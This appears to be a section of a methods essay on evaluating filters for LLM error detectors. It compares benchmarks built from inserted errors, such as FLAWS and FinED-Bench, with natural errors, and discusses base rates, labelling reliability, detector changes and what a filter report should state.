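Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, inserted errors into machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro first listed the paper's main claims, then changed the text to undermine one of them. A fresh call to the same model discarded errors that were invalid or too easy. Finally, the researchers gave the model the altered paper, told it that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the model found it. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained, and the benchmark has 713 papers with one inserted error each.

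*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a benchmark built from 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Experts wrote examples of 15 kinds of error, such as impossible dates, misused terms and contradictory clauses. GPT-4o used these examples to insert similar errors into the documents, then judged whether each one suited its context. Three experts reviewed each remaining error, and the final benchmark contains 4,123 errors.

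| | FLAWS | FinED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by the model that made the errors | Discards errors it can find | Keeps errors it considers suitable |
| Human review | Sample of 118 errors | Every error |
| Best detector | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Recall of the best detector | 39%, with up to 10 passages per paper | 67% |
| Precision of the best detector | Not measured | 38% |

The screening in FLAWS makes recall look low because it removes every error that a strong model finds, which makes the test harder. In the last screening step, GPT-5 found 53% of the errors it had inserted. When tested on papers containing errors it had missed, it found 31%. Part of this drop may have other causes, since GPT-5 read the papers' source code in the first search and PDFs in the second. Xi and colleagues recognised that the screening could distort comparisons between models, and their ranking leaves out results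 where the same model inserted the errors and searched for them.

The screening in FinED-Bench may favour GPT-4o. Errors that GPT-4o doesn't recognise are less likely to pass its own check, and the experts could not restore errors it had rejected. GPT-4o's F1 was 48%, ahead of 43% for the second-best model, Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o may just be the better detector, since most of its competitors were small models. Testing the models on errors made and screened by an unrelated model would show whether the screening gave GPT-4o an advantage.

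Neither benchmark is a good source of false-positive rates. Published documents contain errors of their own, and a detector that finds one may get no credit for it. He et al. counted an average of 3.7 errors per document in a separate set of 50 real financial documents. If the documents in FinED-Bench also had 3.7 unlabelled errors each, and GPT-4o found them as often as it found the inserted ones, its precision would be about 71% instead of 38%. FinED-Bench also requires a detector to name the right kind of error, so flagging a real error counts as a false positive if the detector names the wrong kind.

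FLAWS doesn't count false alarms. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, and nobody established how many of the passages unrelated to the inserted error pointed to other real mistakes.

### Inserted errors compared with natural ones

Detectors can do much worse on natural errors than on artificial ones. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. They imitated the common kinds of mistake by replacing words and numbers in other articles. GPT-5.4's F1 for picking out the wrong words was 52% on the altered articles but 17% on 147 real corrections.

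The gap has several possible causes. Errors in a published newspaper have already got past its editors, and Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that finding them takes more background knowledge. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so part of the gap could come from different error rates in the two test sets. Some of the inserted errors were clearly unsuitable. The researchers found 30 altered articles that contained no factual error and 75 where bad grammar or the replacement itself gave the error away.

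Making inserted errors harder to find doesn't necessarily make them realistic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all of the first set, so he began deleting important information as well as changing it. Eleven systems and settings together then found 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak doesn't know how often real papers contain errors like these.

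People can't reliably judge by eye how realistic a set of errors is. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 84% of programs with model-made errors for students' work, and rated the errors more plausible than students' real ones. But 68% of the model-made errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, while students' errors were more varied.

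Testing a filter on a narrow set of errors can hide how many correct flags it removes. A rule like BLUEmed's withdraws a flag unless the detector names a wrong term and its replacement. In a test made only of swapped words, such a rule could keep every correct flag. But 30 of the 234 newspaper corrections (13%) concerned whole phrases that no single replacement could fix, and the rule might withdraw correct flags on all of them.

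Inserted errors are still useful for finding rules that lose true flags, because a rule that withdraws flags on obvious inserted errors will probably withdraw them on natural errors too. Keeping the flags on inserted errors is weaker evidence that a rule will keep them on natural ones. Teams should use unaltered documents to measure how many false alarms get past the filter, since inserting errors doesn't produce the false alarms that a detector raises in ordinary work.

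### Test sets with too many errors

Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary work. In Iwamoto and colleagues' synthetic test set, 1,100 of the 1,200 articles were altered to contain an error, leaving only 100 unaltered articles for measuring false alarms.

Besides raising precision, an inflated base rate can make a filter look less useful than it is. Take the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and a filter with 95% retention and 40% pass-through. The filter lowers recall to 85.5% and the false-positive rate to 4%. Precision changes as follows:

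| Documents with an error | Precision before filtering | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 18% |

The filter more than doubles precision in ordinary work, where errors are few, but seems to make little difference in the balanced test. A team should therefore use the test to measure recall, the false-positive rate, retention and pass-through, then calculate precision for the base rate it expects in use.

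Reweighting test results to match the natural mix of errors works only if the test errors are otherwise similar to natural ones. FinED-Bench has about as many errors per document as the 50 real documents, but it deliberately includes a larger share that require financial reasoning (27%, compared with 18% in the real documents). Reweighting Qwen3-14B's results to match the real documents raises its recall from about 38% to 40%. The adjustment could matter more for a filter if one of its rules mainly affects one kind of error.

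Often nobody knows the natural mix. Litvak suggests estimating it by running the best available detectors on real papers and correcting for the errors they miss. If they find only 10% of one kind, each error of that kind they find would count as ten. He points out that this fails for kinds that no detector finds, because the correction leaves a count of zero unchanged.

### Reliable labels

Retention is very sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a good filter withdraws many false flags and very few true ones. The three-rule filter withdraws 240 false flags and 5 true ones. If reviewers mislabel 2% of all false flags as true, they will count about 10 true flags among those withdrawn, and the filter's measured retention will be 91% instead of 95%. A third person should therefore recheck every withdrawn flag that the first two labelled true.

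Reviewers should not know whether the filter kept a flag, because they may trust its decision and look less carefully at the flags it removed. Ideally, they should also not be the people who built the filter. Bianchi and colleagues labelled their own checker's flags, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful one. If two reviewers label each flag, the team can at least see how often the answer is unclear.

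How a study handles disputed cases can change its results. In FLAWS, pairs of annotators judged whether a detector had found the inserted error, and disagreed in 32 of 285 cases. Xi and colleagues left those 32 out when they tested their automatic scoring method, which matched the annotators in 246 of the remaining 253 cases, or 97%. If it had been right in half of the disputed cases, the figure would have been 92%. The disputed cases are probably the hardest to score, so leaving them out makes the method look better.

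The simplest way to handle disputed flags when testing a filter is to calculate retention twice, counting them first as real errors and then as false alarms. If the filter looks acceptable in only one calculation, the team needs a clearer definition of an error before it can judge the filter.

High agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee that their labels are right. The experts who reviewed FinED-Bench had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they were reviewing sentences that GPT-4o had altered, which is easier than deciding whether an unexpected flag on an unaltered sentence is correct.

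### When the detector changes

A test result applies only to the detector, prompt and type of document in the test. A new detector may raise different false alarms, and the old rules may withdraw its true flags. For example, the hedging rule would do this if the new model used "might" in almost every explanation.

None of the filter studies discussed in the earlier sections applied the same rules to a different detector and measured how many true flags they removed. The closest evidence comes from the PALLA experiment, which tested each model's filters on other models' outputs.

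Other results do show that the flags can change a great deal with the set-up. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same financial documents in eight ways, varying whether the prompt included examples, whether the document was whole or in pieces, and whether the model was asked about all kinds of error at once or one at a time. Precision ranged from 12%, or about seven false flags for every true one, to 47%, or about one false flag for every true one. A filter tested under one of these set-ups would receive a very different list of flags under another.

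Performance also varies with the type of document. The best F1 that any model achieved in FinED-Bench was about 60% on industry research reports but only 10% on bond prospectuses, which are much longer.

A detector can also change without the team's knowledge. Litvak notes that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and that the two commercial review tools he tested don't show their version, so he recorded the date of every run.

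A team that saves its labelled flags can rerun the filter on them as soon as it changes a rule. If the detector changes, the team has to label a new sample, because the new detector's flags have no labels yet.

Between full tests, a team can regularly check a few withdrawn flags. Suppose 2% of the flags a filter withdraws are normally true, and the team checks 20 at random each month. It will find two or more true flags in only about 6% of months. If the share rises to 20%, it will do so in 93% of months. Two true flags in one sample are therefore a good reason to run the full test again. The check is too small to catch a modest change, such as a rise from 2% to 4%.

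### What to report

A report on a filter should state:

- the detector, its prompt and version, the dates of the runs, and the rules in the order they ran
- where the test items came from, how many contained errors, and how anyone inserted or screened those errors
- the numbers of true and false flags before and after filtering, for the whole filter and with each rule left out
- how many withdrawn flags and unflagged items people checked, how many errors they found, and the resulting intervals for retention and recall
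- who labelled the flags, whether they knew the filter's decisions, how often they disagreed, and how the disputed cases affect the results
- which changes to the detector, prompt or documents will require a new test
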